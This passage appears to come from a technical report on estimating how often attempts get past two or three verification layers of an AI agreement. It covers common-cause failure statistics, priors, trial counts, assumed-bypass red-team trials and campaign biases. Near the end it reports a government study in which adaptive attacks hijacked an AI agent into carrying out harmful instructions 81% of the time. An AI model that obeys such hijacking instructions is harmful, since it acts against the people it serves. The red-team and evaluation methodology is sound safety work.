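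The calculation uses the same updating formula as before, (n_k + s·t_k) / (N + s). For each alpha factor, the analyst evaluates the formula at the lower limit on t_k with each of the two limits on s, and takes the smaller result as the bottom of the range. The top is the larger of the two results at the upper limit on t_k.

Few people have an opinion about s itself, so Troffaes and colleagues translate it into two questions about imaginary data:

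- How many single failures in a row would halve your upper probability of a multiple failure? The answer is the upper limit on s.
- How many multiple failures in a row would halve your lower probability of a single failure? The answer is the lower limit on s.

The rules follow from the formula. Suppose the upper limit on the prior mean for double failures is 0.03 and the upper limit on s is 10. After ten single failures, the upper estimate is 10 × 0.03 / (10 + 10), or 0.015. If the lower limit on s is 1 and the lower limit on the prior mean for single failures is 0.95, one multiple failure reduces the lower estimate to 0.95 / 2, or 0.475.

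They chose 1 and 10 for their example and thought values in that range reasonable for common-cause failures. The gap between them is cautious, because it takes ten events without a joint failure to halve the estimated risk of one, but only one joint failure to halve the confidence that failures will be single. A fixed s of 2 is common elsewhere in statistics. Troffaes and Kelly (2011), in *Modelling Common-Cause Failures Under Severe Prior Uncertainty*, call it "usually a horrible choice" here, because it lets a zero count pull the estimate too close to zero.

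For the 36 events, the informed means can serve as limits: at least 0.95 for single failures and at most 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005 for the others. With s between 1 and 10, the posterior range is 0.967 to 0.978 for α_1, 0.022 to 0.028 for α_2, 0 to 0.0033 for α_3 and 0 to 0.0011 for α_4. (The paper prints 0.027 as the lower end for α_2, but its own formula gives 1/46, or 0.022.)

Even the top of the range for α_4 is less than one-twentieth of the flat prior's estimate. The set excludes the flat prior because the analyst has ruled out prior means above 0.005. Such a range therefore protects against false precision within the analyst's limits, but not against limits that are too narrow.

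*A Robust Data Driven Approach to Quantifying Common-Cause Failure in Power Networks* (Troffaes and Blake, 2013) extended the alpha-factor model to components with unequal failure rates, again with a set of priors. For two unlike layers, applying the set directly to q is simpler, since a beta distribution is a Dirichlet distribution with two outcomes. The two questions then concern attempts that A has missed. The upper limit on s is the number of these attempts that B would have to flag in a row to halve the upper estimate of q. The lower limit is the number that B would have to miss in a row to halve the lower estimate of its chance of flagging one.

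Suppose the analysts agree that the prior mean of q is between 10% and 50% and that s is between 1 and 10. After the campaign, in which B missed three of the nine attempts, the posterior mean of q is between 4/19 and 8/19, or 21% and 42%. Multiplying by A's estimated miss rate of 14.3% gives a joint miss probability between 3% and 6%.

### When the data contradict the prior

Sometimes the results are very surprising under the prior, which statisticians call *prior-data conflict*. Evans and colleagues check for it with a tail probability. Before seeing the results, the analyst can use the prior to calculate how likely each possible result is. If the actual result lies far in the tail of this distribution, either something very unlikely has happened or the prior is wrong.

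With INL's generic prior, the probability of at least three joint misses in 13 failure events is 1.4%, a clear warning that the prior conflicts with the data. With the strainer prior, it is 19%. With the Beta(1, 4) prior on q from the earlier conditional model, the probability of at least three misses in nine attempts is 29%, so there is no sign of conflict. Passing this test is weak support for a prior, though, because a flat prior makes all ten possible results for nine attempts equally likely and would pass whatever happened.

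Ordinary updating gives no such warning, because it averages the prior and the data even when they disagree badly. *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010) gives an example with a prior from the same family that INL uses. The prior mean for a pump's probability of failing to start is 0.1%. If the pump then failed 25 times in 50 attempts, the posterior mean would be only about 5%. The prior is supposed to contain little information, but it gives high failure rates almost no probability.

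A *mixture* of two priors works better. Kelly and colleagues describe one with a component for normal pumps and another for degraded ones. For verification, an analyst might give 80% of the probability to Beta(1, 9), for layers with little in common, and 20% to Beta(5, 5), for layers with a serious shared weakness. If B missed eight of the nine attempts, the probability of a serious shared weakness would rise from 20% to about 99%, and the mean of q would be 68%. A single beta prior with the same mean as the mixture and a weight of 10 would give a mean of only 52%. But the mixture requires the analyst to justify five numbers instead of two.

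A set of priors shows conflict differently, by giving a wider range. The next table again uses the limits of 10% and 50%, and compares a fixed s with an interval.

| Attempts that B misses, out of the nine that A missed | Range for q with s = 10 | Range for q with s from 1 to 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5–26% | 1–26% |
| 3 | 21–42% | 21–42% |
| 8 | 47–68% | 47–85% |

With a fixed s, the range is always 21 percentage points wide, however surprising the result. With an interval for s, it grows to 38 points when B misses eight of the nine, because the data shift some priors in the set more than others. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) proposes sets with a different shape, which also give a narrower range when the data agree strongly with the prior.

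An analyst who finds a conflict between the prior and the data may want to change the prior, but this can easily become a way of choosing the answer. The owners' group that borrowed priors for portable equipment kept widening each one until the posterior looked reasonable. Gentillon and colleagues called this unacceptable because the data then influence the result twice. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes a more disciplined method, in which the analyst lists increasingly vague priors before seeing the data and moves along the list only until the conflict disappears. Campaign organisers could publish such a list with the coding rules before the first trial.

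### Ranges for parties that disagree

The parties to an AI agreement would have reasons to prefer different priors. A state that wants fewer inspections on its territory would benefit from a prior close to independence, while a state that fears cheating by its rival would favour one with strong dependence. If they had to agree on a single prior, they would spend much of the negotiation arguing over the campaign's result before it began. With a set of priors, each state can supply one of the set's limits, and both can check the arithmetic.

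A state could try to abuse this by proposing an absurd limit on the prior mean, but the weight s restricts how much that can change the result. Even if the prior mean of q could be anything from 0 to 100%, the range of posterior means after n relevant attempts could be no wider than s / (n + s). With nine attempts, that is 53 percentage points if s can be as high as 10, and 18 if it can be as high as 2. The parties should therefore agree on the upper limit on s before they argue about the means. That limit also determines how many trials they will need before the data outweigh their prior opinions.

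The obvious objection to a wide range is that it doesn't help an inspectorate decide whether to accept a stack of layers or demand another one. "Between 3% and 6%" may look like a refusal to answer. Wishart and colleagues would consult experts when an estimate is too wide, but if the experts come from rival states, relying on their judgement reopens the dispute over the prior.

A range of estimates is enough to make a decision if the whole range lies on one side of the relevant threshold. Troffaes and colleagues give a fictional example of two power lines that supply the same customers. National statistics put the share of double failures at 10–20%, while the local record has three in 11, or 27%. Despite this conflict, they estimate that the customers will lose power between 0.19 and 0.24 times a year. An engineer who could tolerate one outage every two years would accept the lines under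 any prior in the set.

For the invented campaign, suppose the agreement allows a joint miss probability of up to 15%. The 3–6% range covers only the posterior means, not the spread around them, so the parties should also compare an upper percentile with the limit. The 95th percentile is about 6% under the most optimistic prior and about 10% under the most pessimistic, so both states could accept the stack without settling their disagreement. If the limit were 5%, the posterior mean would pass under the first prior but fail under the second, so a verdict based on a single prior would depend on whose prior the parties used.

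## How many trials would be informative?

The parties' upper limit on the prior weight determines how much evidence is needed to outweigh their opinions. A campaign may have other aims, such as showing that joint misses are rarer than some threshold, or testing whether the layers are independent or strongly dependent. Depending on the aim, the organisers may need fewer than ten trials or several thousand. The simplest calculations treat every trial as an independent draw with the same miss probabilities, so they overstate how informative most real campaigns are.

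### Outweighing the prior

The weight s counts failure events, and most trials do not produce one. If two independent layers each miss 10% of attempts, at least one of them misses in 19% of trials (p(2 − p) with p = 0.1). INL's generic prior for pairs has a weight of 22.9, so the data carry as much weight as the prior after 22.9 / 0.19, or about 120 trials. If each layer misses only 2%, failure events make up 3.96% of trials and the campaign needs about 580. With prior weights of 1 to 10, which Troffaes and colleagues thought reasonable, the campaign would need between 5 and 53 trials if each layer misses 10%.

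Dependence increases the number of trials needed, because layers that miss the same attempts produce fewer failure events. With 10% miss rates and a conditional miss probability of 50%, only 15% of trials produce failure events, so it takes about 153 trials for the data to carry as much weight as INL's prior. The true α_2 is 0.33, but after 153 typical trials the posterior mean would still be about 0.18, which corresponds to a conditional miss probability of 30%. To give the data nine tenths of the weight, the organisers would need about 206 failure events, or nearly 1,400 trials.

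A prior on q, the conditional miss probability, is much easier to outweigh. Beta(1, 4) has a weight of 5, so five attempts that A misses are enough, or about 50 trials if A misses 10%. Two states that disagree about the prior will care more about how far apart their estimates remain. If their prior means for q are 10% and 50% and s can be as high as 10, the gap after n attempts that A missed is at least 4 / (n + 10). Narrowing it to ten percentage points takes 30 such attempts, or about 300 trials.

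### Showing that joint misses are rare

Suppose that no attempt gets past both layers. If the joint miss probability were p, such a clean record would have a chance of (1 − p)^n in n trials. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a bound below 1%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 298.1, so the campaign needs 299 trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to trained control policies, for which about 45 failure-free runs show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. For tighter bounds, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 2,995 trials for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

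A stack is likely to pass 299 trials without a joint miss only if its joint miss rate is well below the 1% limit. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks have a joint miss rate of exactly 1% and would pass 5% of the time. If each layer missed 3%, they would pass about 76% of the time. If the organisers decide beforehand to tolerate one joint miss, they need 473 trials, and for two they need 628. *CORE-RL* suggests adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort but gives the stack several chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds unless the organisers correct for it.

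Testing each layer alone does not reduce the number of trials needed to reach this goal. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Bishop and Povyakalo about systems that fail only when every component fails. If nothing is assumed about how the components' failures depend on each other, failure-free tests of single components give no stronger bound than the same number of failure-free tests of the whole system. So 150 clean tests of A and 150 of B give the same 1% bound as 300 clean joint trials, since both layers might miss exactly the same attempts.

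### Telling independence from strong dependence

Now suppose that earlier tests have established that each layer misses 10% of attempts, and the organisers want to know whether the joint miss probability is 1% or 5%. Each possible outcome of a trial favours one of the two hypotheses:

| Outcome | Probability if independent | Probability if dependent | Evidence from one such trial |
|---|---:|---:|---|
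| Both layers miss | 1% | 5% | 5 to 1 for dependence |
| Exactly one misses | 18% | 10% | 1.8 to 1 for independence |
| Neither misses | 81% | 85% | 1.05 to 1 for dependence |

The ratios multiply from trial to trial, so their logarithms add. If the layers are in fact independent, the average logarithm in favour of independence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) + 0.18 × ln(0.18/0.10) + 0.81 × ln(0.81/0.85) = 0.0507 per trial

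Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or 3.00, so reaching it takes 3.00 / 0.0507, or about 59 trials. If the layers are dependent, the same calculation with the other column of probabilities gives 0.0627 per trial in favour of dependence, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 48 trials.

Both figures are averages, and the results of individual campaigns vary a lot. After 59 trials of independent layers, there is only about a 50% chance that the evidence has reached 20 to 1, and a 9% chance that it favours dependence. The organisers need about 150 trials for a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1, whichever hypothesis is true. The invented 60-trial campaign, with three joint misses, ten single misses and 47 attempts caught by both layers, would give 3.4 to 1 for dependence if both miss rates were 10%.

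These numbers depend on a log of what each layer did. If the organisers recorded only whether the whole stack missed each attempt, they would need about 121 trials instead of 59, or 73 instead of 48.

They also depend on the 10% miss rates being right. If those rates are held fixed, 100 trials with no misses by either layer would give odds of 124 to 1 for dependence. Littlewood and colleagues got a similarly absurd result from fixed failure rates.

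### Giving the red team a way past one layer

Most of the information in a joint campaign comes from the few attempts that A misses. In the 10% example, these attempts make up a tenth of the trials but provide 73% of the expected evidence if the layers are independent and 82% if they are not. The organisers can deliberately produce such cases with *assumed-bypass trials*, in which they give the red team a way past one layer, such as a valid signing key for the chip log, and test the attempt against the remaining layers.

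Every trial of this kind bears on q. If q is 10% under independence and 50% under dependence, the average evidence when the layers are independent is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.368 per trial

This is about seven times as much as a joint trial provides, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 8 trials. If the layers are dependent, the figure is 0.511 and about 6 trials are enough. To have at least a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1 under either hypothesis, the organisers need 17 trials instead of 150.

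The next table gives the average number of trials needed for 20-to-1 evidence in some other cases. The first number in each cell applies if the layers are independent and the second if they are dependent.

| Each layer's miss rate | Values of q to tell apart | Joint trials | Assumed-bypass trials |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10% or 50% | 59 / 48 | 8 / 6 |
| 10% | 10% or 20% | 692 / 590 | 82 / 67 |
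| 2% | 2% or 50% | 193 / 106 | 5 / 2 |

Moderate dependence takes many trials to detect by either method. A dependence ratio of 2 doubles the number of violations that get through, but it takes more than ten times as many trials to establish as a ratio of 5. The last row shows that with better layers, joint trials are less efficient because A misses so few attempts, but assumed-bypass trials are more efficient because the results expected under the two hypotheses differ more.

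Assumed-bypass trials also help with the upper bound. If A is known to miss 10% of attempts, the joint miss probability is below 1% whenever q is below 10%. If B flags 29 assumed-bypass trials in a row, q is below 10% with 95% confidence.

If A's miss rate is also unknown, the organisers can borrow a method from tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Evaluators divide a dangerous task into ordered milestones and start the AI agent from a prepared state at each one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the probability that the agent completes the whole task, given that it fails every trial. Here the first milestone is getting past A, and the second is getting past B after A. For a joint bound of 1% at 95% confidence, their method requires 15 failed attempts at each stage and no successes, or 30 trials in all. In the worst case consistent with these results, both stages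 have the same miss probability p, where (1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 9.5% and p² = 0.9%.

So 30 trials can replace 299, but the shorter campaign is harder to pass. If A and B each miss 3% of attempts independently, B has a 40% chance of catching all 30 attempts, while the two layers together have a 76% chance of catching all 299 in the joint trials. Using fewer trials also depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The trials do not test this assumption, which for verification means that B is at least as likely to catch an attempt after a real miss by A as after the bypass the organisers provided.

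The bound applies to one attempt, but a violator may make many. In a reanalysis of a published AI evaluation, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider four milestones with ten failed tries at each. Under their assumptions, these results imply that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 tries if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 tries if the agent keeps its progress. A violator whose stolen signing key still works after a failed attempt is closer to the second case.

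### When attempts resemble one another

A red team reuses its ideas, so its twentieth attempt usually adds less than its first. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with the *design effect*, which Kaur applies to families of similar test prompts. If each team makes m of the n attempts and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same team,

effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

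With five teams making 20 attempts each and a within-team correlation of 0.3, the effective number of trials is 100 / 6.7, or about 15. Twenty teams making five attempts each would provide about 45 effective trials from the same total.

Making more attempts per team soon stops helping, because no team can contribute more than 1/ρ effective trials. With ρ = 0.3, five teams could make 1,000 attempts each and still have fewer than 17 effective trials between them. This limits how much AI agents can add to a campaign, even though they can make thousands of similar attempts cheaply. To match 299 independent trials at this correlation, the organisers would need at least 90 separate teams or agents, however many attempts each made. Restarting an agent clears its memory of earlier attempts, but it still uses the same model and so has the same blind spots. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that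 using agents from different companies may not help much either.

The design effect describes how precisely a campaign estimates an average, and it is only a rough guide to interpreting a campaign with no joint misses. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each team's miss probability is drawn from a beta distribution. If five teams run 100 trials without a joint miss, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is 3% if all the trials are independent and about 10% under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.3. The clean-record formula with 15 effective trials would give 18%, which is too pessimistic. The choice of ρ matters at least as much as the choice of method, and five teams provide little information about ρ.

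If a team adapts each attempt to the result of the last, Kaur would count the whole sequence as one trial. An independent repetition would need a new operator or random seed and no shared information. A single campaign can still be informative if the team is good at finding weaknesses that exist and rarely succeeds when there are none. Kaur recommends measuring the team's success rate on a positive control, a system known to have the problem. For verification, the organisers could plant a shared weakness in a copy of the stack. Suppose a sound stack never produces a joint miss. If teams exploit the planted weakness in 90% of campaigns, one campaign without a joint miss is evidence of 10 to 1 against such a weakness. If they exploit it in only 20%, the evidence is 1.25 to 1, however many attempts each campaign includes.

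Organisers can also check whether an agent is still producing new kinds of attempt. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next attempt will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of attempts so far. If 1,000 attempts fall into 12 kinds and two of these have appeared only once, that chance is about 0.2%, and it is time to change the agent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of failure modes that testers have not yet seen. The bound is valid whenever they choose to stop, but it covers only failures that the same source of tests could eventually produce, so it cannot reveal kinds of attempt that the agent would never make.

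### When clean trials lower confidence

Calculating the design effect requires a value for the correlation, but often nobody knows whether the trials are correlated at all. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this uncertainty in a Bayesian analysis. Their model has two unknowns, the probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is 1, either every test fails or none does. They then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's stated prior beliefs.

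In one example, an assessor starts out 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Failure-free tests raise the assessor's confidence at first but eventually lower it. A simpler, invented example for verification layers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the organisers consider three explanations for the results of a campaign:

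- The stack is sound, with a joint miss probability of 0.2%, and the trials are independent (75% prior probability).
- The joint miss probability is 5% and the trials are independent (20%).
- The joint miss probability is 5%, but all the attempts are so alike that they share one outcome (5%).

| Trials without a joint miss | Probability that the stack is sound |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75% |
| 50 | 92% |
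| 100 | 93% |
| 300 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 2,000 | 22% |

The first hundred trials nearly eliminate the second explanation. After that, a continued clean record becomes suspicious, because even a sound stack would probably miss something in 1,000 trials. If all the attempts share one outcome, the chance of a clean record is 95% at any length. A single joint miss among 300 trials would rule out this third explanation and leave the organisers almost certain that the stack was sound. Salako and Zhao likewise find that a few failures can eventually support more confidence than none. They also consider weaker correlations, which a single failure would not rule out, so a system that has failed usually needs many more successful tests.

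Confidence doesn't fall this way if the assessor thinks the system might be perfect. Perfection is plausible for a very simple reactor shutdown program but hard to believe of a stack that includes human inspectors.

In their worst case, even a tiny doubt about independence can matter. After 100,000 failure-free tests, an assessor who is certain the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0047%. If the assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to 10%, about 2,000 times as high. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao give positive and negative correlation a prior probability of 5% each. Confidence rises and then falls under all three priors they try. Changing the probability of negative correlation makes no noticeable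 difference.

These results use the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, so organisers need not accept them as their own estimates. They are still a good reason to investigate a long clean record before extending it. Salako and Zhao mention that such a record can result from tests that are too easy or from a faulty method of judging the results. A few control attempts that should get past both layers would help reveal faulty judging.

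### Three layers

If three independent layers each miss 10% of attempts, all three will miss the same attempt one time in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the actual rate is below that would take 2,995 joint trials in which no attempt gets past all three layers.

The generic prior that Ma and colleagues fitted for groups of three has a weight of about 59. At least one of the three layers misses in 27.1% of trials, so the data reach equal weight after about 218 trials. There is an 80% chance that none of those trials produces a triple miss. In that case the estimate of α_3 would be half its prior mean, 0.0023 instead of 0.0047. This is below the 0.0037 that independent layers would produce, so a campaign too short to contain a triple miss would make the layers look better than independent.

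Bypasses save even more trials when there are three layers. Suppose the organisers want to know whether the third layer, C, misses 10% or 50% of the attempts that get past A and B. If A and B are independent, one attempt in 100 gets past both, so about 800 joint trials would yield eight relevant cases. If the team could bypass both layers, it could run those eight trials directly on C. For an upper bound of 0.1% on triple misses, the milestone method needs ten clean trials at each of three stages, or 30 in all, compared with 2,995 clean joint trials. However, the method now relies on two artificial bypasses, and if each layer really missed 10% of attempts, there would be only a 4% chance that all 30 trials were clean.

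### Whether to run another trial

Twenty to one is a conventional standard, and the decision may call for a different one. Kaur derives the standard from the harm each error would do. If accepting an unsafe system is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that it is unsafe are O to 1, the evidence of safety must reach L × O to 1. Suppose an inspectorate begins with even odds on strong dependence, and wrongly accepting the stack would be 100 times as bad as demanding an unnecessary extra layer. It needs evidence of 100 to 1, which takes an average of 91 joint trials or 13 assumed-bypass trials if the layers are independent. If it began with odds of 4 to 1 against dependence, it would need 25 to 1, or an average of 64 joint trials.

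Further trials are worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. In the invented 60-trial campaign, the estimated joint miss probability was 4.1%. If the parties would accept any estimate up to 15%, ten more trials could not change their decision, because even ten joint misses would raise the estimate only to 14.6%. That many misses would, however, also be a good reason to abandon the prior. If the limit were 5%, one more joint miss would change the decision, since it would raise the estimate to 5.2%.

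We can estimate what that next trial is worth in money, again with invented figures. Suppose a violator will make one attempt, an undetected violation would cost $1 billion, and an extra layer certain to catch it would cost $50 million. The extra layer is then worth buying if the joint miss probability is above 5%. The next joint trial has a 4.1% chance of producing a joint miss, which would raise the expected loss to $51.6 million, $1.6 million more than the layer costs. The trial is therefore worth 4.1% of $1.6 million, or about $67,000. If it costs more than that, the organisers should not run it on its own.

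A single assumed-bypass trial would be worth nothing here, since even a miss would raise the estimate only to 4.8%. Two such trials would be worth about $340,000, because there is a 9.5% chance that B misses both, which would raise the estimate to 5.4%. Two joint trials would be worth about $108,000. Organisers who judged trials one at a time would therefore reject the more valuable kind, so they should compare whole batches.

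The answer also depends on each state's prior. Two states with priors for q of Beta(1, 9) and Beta(5, 5) would start at opposite ends of the earlier 3–6% range, and no single trial would move either estimate across the 5% limit. If both states accepted the bypass as realistic, four flags in a row by layer B would bring the second state's estimate just below the limit, and five misses in a row would push the first state's above it.

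## How does the design of a campaign bias the estimate?

Running more trials reduces random error, but not the errors that come from how organisers choose, stop and score the trials. Those errors can hide real dependence between layers or make independent layers look dependent. In the examples below, any numbers without a named source are invented.

### Stopping a trial once A has flagged it

Trials are expensive, so organisers may want to end each one as soon as layer A flags it. As the conditional model showed, they could then still estimate the joint miss probability, but not the dependence ratio.

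In the 60-trial campaign, A missed nine attempts and B missed three of those nine. Suppose the organisers had stopped the other 51 trials when A flagged them. An analyst might then take three out of nine, or 33%, as B's overall miss rate. The dependence ratio would be exactly 1, as it would in every campaign run this way, because the analyst would be dividing B's conditional miss probability by itself. Another analyst might assume that B would have caught all 51, which would make B's overall miss rate 3/60, or 5%, and the ratio 6.7, compared with 2.9 from the full record.

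Studies of medical tests have a similar problem, known as verification bias. Researchers measuring how well a blood test detects a cancer need biopsies to establish who has the disease, but doctors seldom order a biopsy after a negative blood test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the cancer. The blood test flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors biopsy all the flagged patients and one in ten of the others. They find 80 cancers in the first group and about two among the unflagged patients they biopsy, so the test seems to detect 98% of cancers when it really detects 80%. If the doctors chose at random which unflagged patients to biopsy, the researchers can correct the figure by counting each of those biopsied patients ten times.

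Campaign organisers can do the same by continuing a random third of the trials that A flags. If B missed one of 17 such trials, the analyst would estimate B's miss rate on attempts that A caught at 5.9%, its overall miss rate at 10% and the ratio at 3.3. The choice has to be random, because continuing only the attempts that seemed most likely to fool B would make the estimate of B's overall miss rate too high and the dependence ratio too low. The organisers should also keep A's flag secret until the trial ends, since inspectors who knew about it would watch the power sensors more closely. B would then catch more of the attempts that A had caught, and the layers would look more dependent than they are.

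### Testing the layers in turn

Nuclear plants often test emergency diesel generators one at a time, so that another stays available, and check the rest only if the first one fails. The NRC calls this staggered testing and has a separate formula for it. For two components, where Q is the probability that a given one fails when needed:

- simultaneous testing: P(both fail) = [2α_2 / (1 + α_2)] × Q
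- staggered testing: P(both fail) = α_2 × Q

With α_2 at 0.0205, the mean of INL's generic prior for pairs, the simultaneous formula gives a probability 1.96 times as high.

The formulas differ because joint failures show up more often in staggered tests. In the earlier two-pump example, testing both pumps together finds 490 failures of each pump alone and 20 joint failures, so α_2 is 0.02. If operators instead alternate which pump they test first, the tests that start with pump A find 490 single failures and 20 joint ones, and so do the tests that start with pump B. That makes 40 joint failures among 1,020 events, so α_2 is 0.039. With the formula that matches its test scheme, each α_2 gives the same joint failure probability, 3.9% of Q.

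The bias arises when an analyst uses data from one testing scheme in the formula for the other. Stott, Britton and colleagues describe this problem in NASA's Constellation spaceflight programme in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*. The programme's engineers used generic alpha factors from reactors but could choose either formula, so a design looked safer if they assumed staggered testing. Stott and colleagues recommend the simultaneous formula for every design, regardless of how its operators test it.

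The failure record often doesn't show which scheme produced it. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, considers diesel generators that fail to start, with 145.4 independent failures and one joint failure of a pair. For use in the simultaneous formula, α_2 is 0.0068 if the tests were simultaneous and 0.0034 if they were staggered. Adding INL's prior narrows the gap to 0.0087 against 0.0057, although the events behind the prior also came from a mixture of schemes. (Degonish's table of joint failure probabilities omits the 2 from the simultaneous formula. With it, the results are 38 and 25 per million demands, instead of 19 and 13.)

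Staggered testing also has a real benefit, because each successful test of one component rules out a joint failure that includes it. Some software calculates this benefit from the test dates. In *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, Krcal and Bäckström (2014) warn against also using the staggered formula with such software, because that would count the benefit twice.

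A red-team campaign would resemble staggered testing if half the attempts started with A and half with B, and the team tried the other layer only after a miss. At the rates in the 60-trial campaign, 60 attempts that started with A would produce three joint misses and six single misses, and 60 that started with B would produce three joint and four single. α_2 would then be 6/16, or 0.375, instead of the 3/13, or 0.23, from simultaneous testing. With the right formula, either record gives a conditional miss probability of 37.5%. Applying the simultaneous formula to the staggered record would give 55%, and applying the staggered formula to the simultaneous record would give 23%. Estimating a, q and r separately, as in the conditional model, avoids the problem because each probability has its own count of trials.

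### Stopping the campaign at the first joint miss

A joint miss is a dramatic result, and organisers may be tempted to end the campaign there. If it happens on trial N, the obvious estimate of the joint miss probability is 1/N. When the true probability is p, this estimate has an average of

[p / (1 − p)] × ln(1/p)

For p = 5%, the average estimate is 15.8%, about three times the true rate. One campaign in 20 would stop after a single trial and give an estimated joint miss rate of 100%. These campaigns alone add five percentage points to the average.

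The simplest way to avoid this bias is to fix the number of trials in advance. If the organisers want to be able to stop early, they can stop at the third joint miss and estimate the probability as 2/(N − 1), where N is the number of trials run. This estimate is right on average, whereas the raw fraction, 3/N, would average 7.2% when the true probability is 5%.

A Bayesian analyst can often ignore the stopping rule. If the only joint miss comes on trial 10, the likelihood of a joint miss rate p is proportional to p(1 − p)^9, whether the organisers planned to run ten trials or to stop at the first joint miss. With a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5%, the posterior mean is 2/30, or 6.7%, in both cases. The prior also limits the effect of an early joint miss. If the true rate is 5%, the posterior mean averages 5.9% across campaigns that stop at the first joint miss.

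This works only if the decision to stop depended on the recorded results, or on something unrelated to the layers, such as the budget. If the organisers stopped because an inspector had privately warned them of a fault that the red team was about to exploit, they acted on evidence that isn't in the log. Some vague priors also depend on the stopping rule. For example, the Jeffreys prior for a campaign of fixed length differs from the one for a campaign that ends at the first joint miss.

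Bayesian methods don't protect the estimate if red teams publish only their successes. Suppose many teams run 20 trials each against stacks with a true joint miss rate of 1%. About 18% of them will see at least one joint miss, and in those campaigns the observed rate averages 5.5%. A builder who publishes only campaigns with no joint misses creates the opposite bias. At a true rate of 5%, about 36% of 20-trial campaigns have none, so a builder who runs eight campaigns would have about three to publish. Readers would see 60 trials without a joint miss and calculate a 95% upper bound of 4.9%, just below the true rate.

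An analyst who knew the rule that decided which campaigns were published could include it in the likelihood, but outsiders rarely know how many went unpublished. It is safer to register every campaign before it starts and agree to publish the result whatever it is, as is planned for Lucid's testbed.

### Mixing easy and hard attempts

The dependence ratio changes with the mix of attempts, as the earlier example of clumsy and skilful evasions showed. Suppose each layer misses 2% of easy attempts and 40% of hard ones, and the layers are independent within each group. In a campaign with equal numbers of both, each layer misses 21% of attempts. The joint miss probability is the average of 0.04% and 16%, or 8.0%. If the layers were independent across the whole campaign, it would be 21% × 21%, or 4.4%, so the dependence ratio is about 1.8.

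Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect in 1985 to explain why separately written programs fail together. In their model, each input has a difficulty θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The dependence ratio is therefore 1 plus the variance divided by the square of the mean. It equals 1 only if every input is equally difficult. For the mixture of easy and hard attempts, the variance is 0.0361 and the squared mean is 0.0441, so the ratio is again 1.8.

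The next table keeps the layers the same and changes only the share of hard attempts.

| Share of hard attempts | Each layer's miss rate | Joint miss probability | Dependence ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.04% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 5.5 |
| 10% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 4.9 |
| 50% | 21% | 8.0% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 36% | 14% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 40% | 16% | 1.0 |

The joint miss probability rises steadily as the attempts get harder, but the ratio is highest when a campaign mixes a few hard attempts with many easy ones. Two honest red teams could therefore report ratios of 5.5 and 1.1 for the same stack, and the team reporting 1.1 would have found many more joint misses.

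Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later let the difficulty of each input differ between programs, which suits verification layers better. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose half the attempts get past A 40% of the time and B 2% of the time, and the other half do the reverse. Each layer misses 21% overall, but the joint miss probability is 0.8% and the ratio is about 0.2. Something like this might happen with chip logs and whistleblowers, if the attempts most likely to get past the chip logs need the most accomplices.

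The remedy is to sort attempts into classes before the campaign and report results for each class. The parties can then calculate the joint miss probability for any mixture of classes they think realistic. This leaves fewer trials in each class. Attempts within a class will also still vary in difficulty, so some of the apparent dependence will remain.

### Teams that learn and layers that change

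A red team usually improves during a campaign. Suppose each layer misses 5% of the first 50 attempts and 25% of the last 50, with independent misses within each half. Over the whole campaign, the joint miss rate is 3.25% and the dependence ratio is 1.4. The ratio suggests a link between the layers, but it is above 1 only because the team improved. The joint miss rate is also about half the 6.25% that the team achieved in the last 50 attempts.

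*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares fixed and adaptive attacks and suggests that learning can matter even more than this. The attackers tried to make an AI agent, running on a model released in October 2024, carry out harmful instructions. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model on one set of tasks and tested them on held-out tasks, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces for which the team had not designed them.

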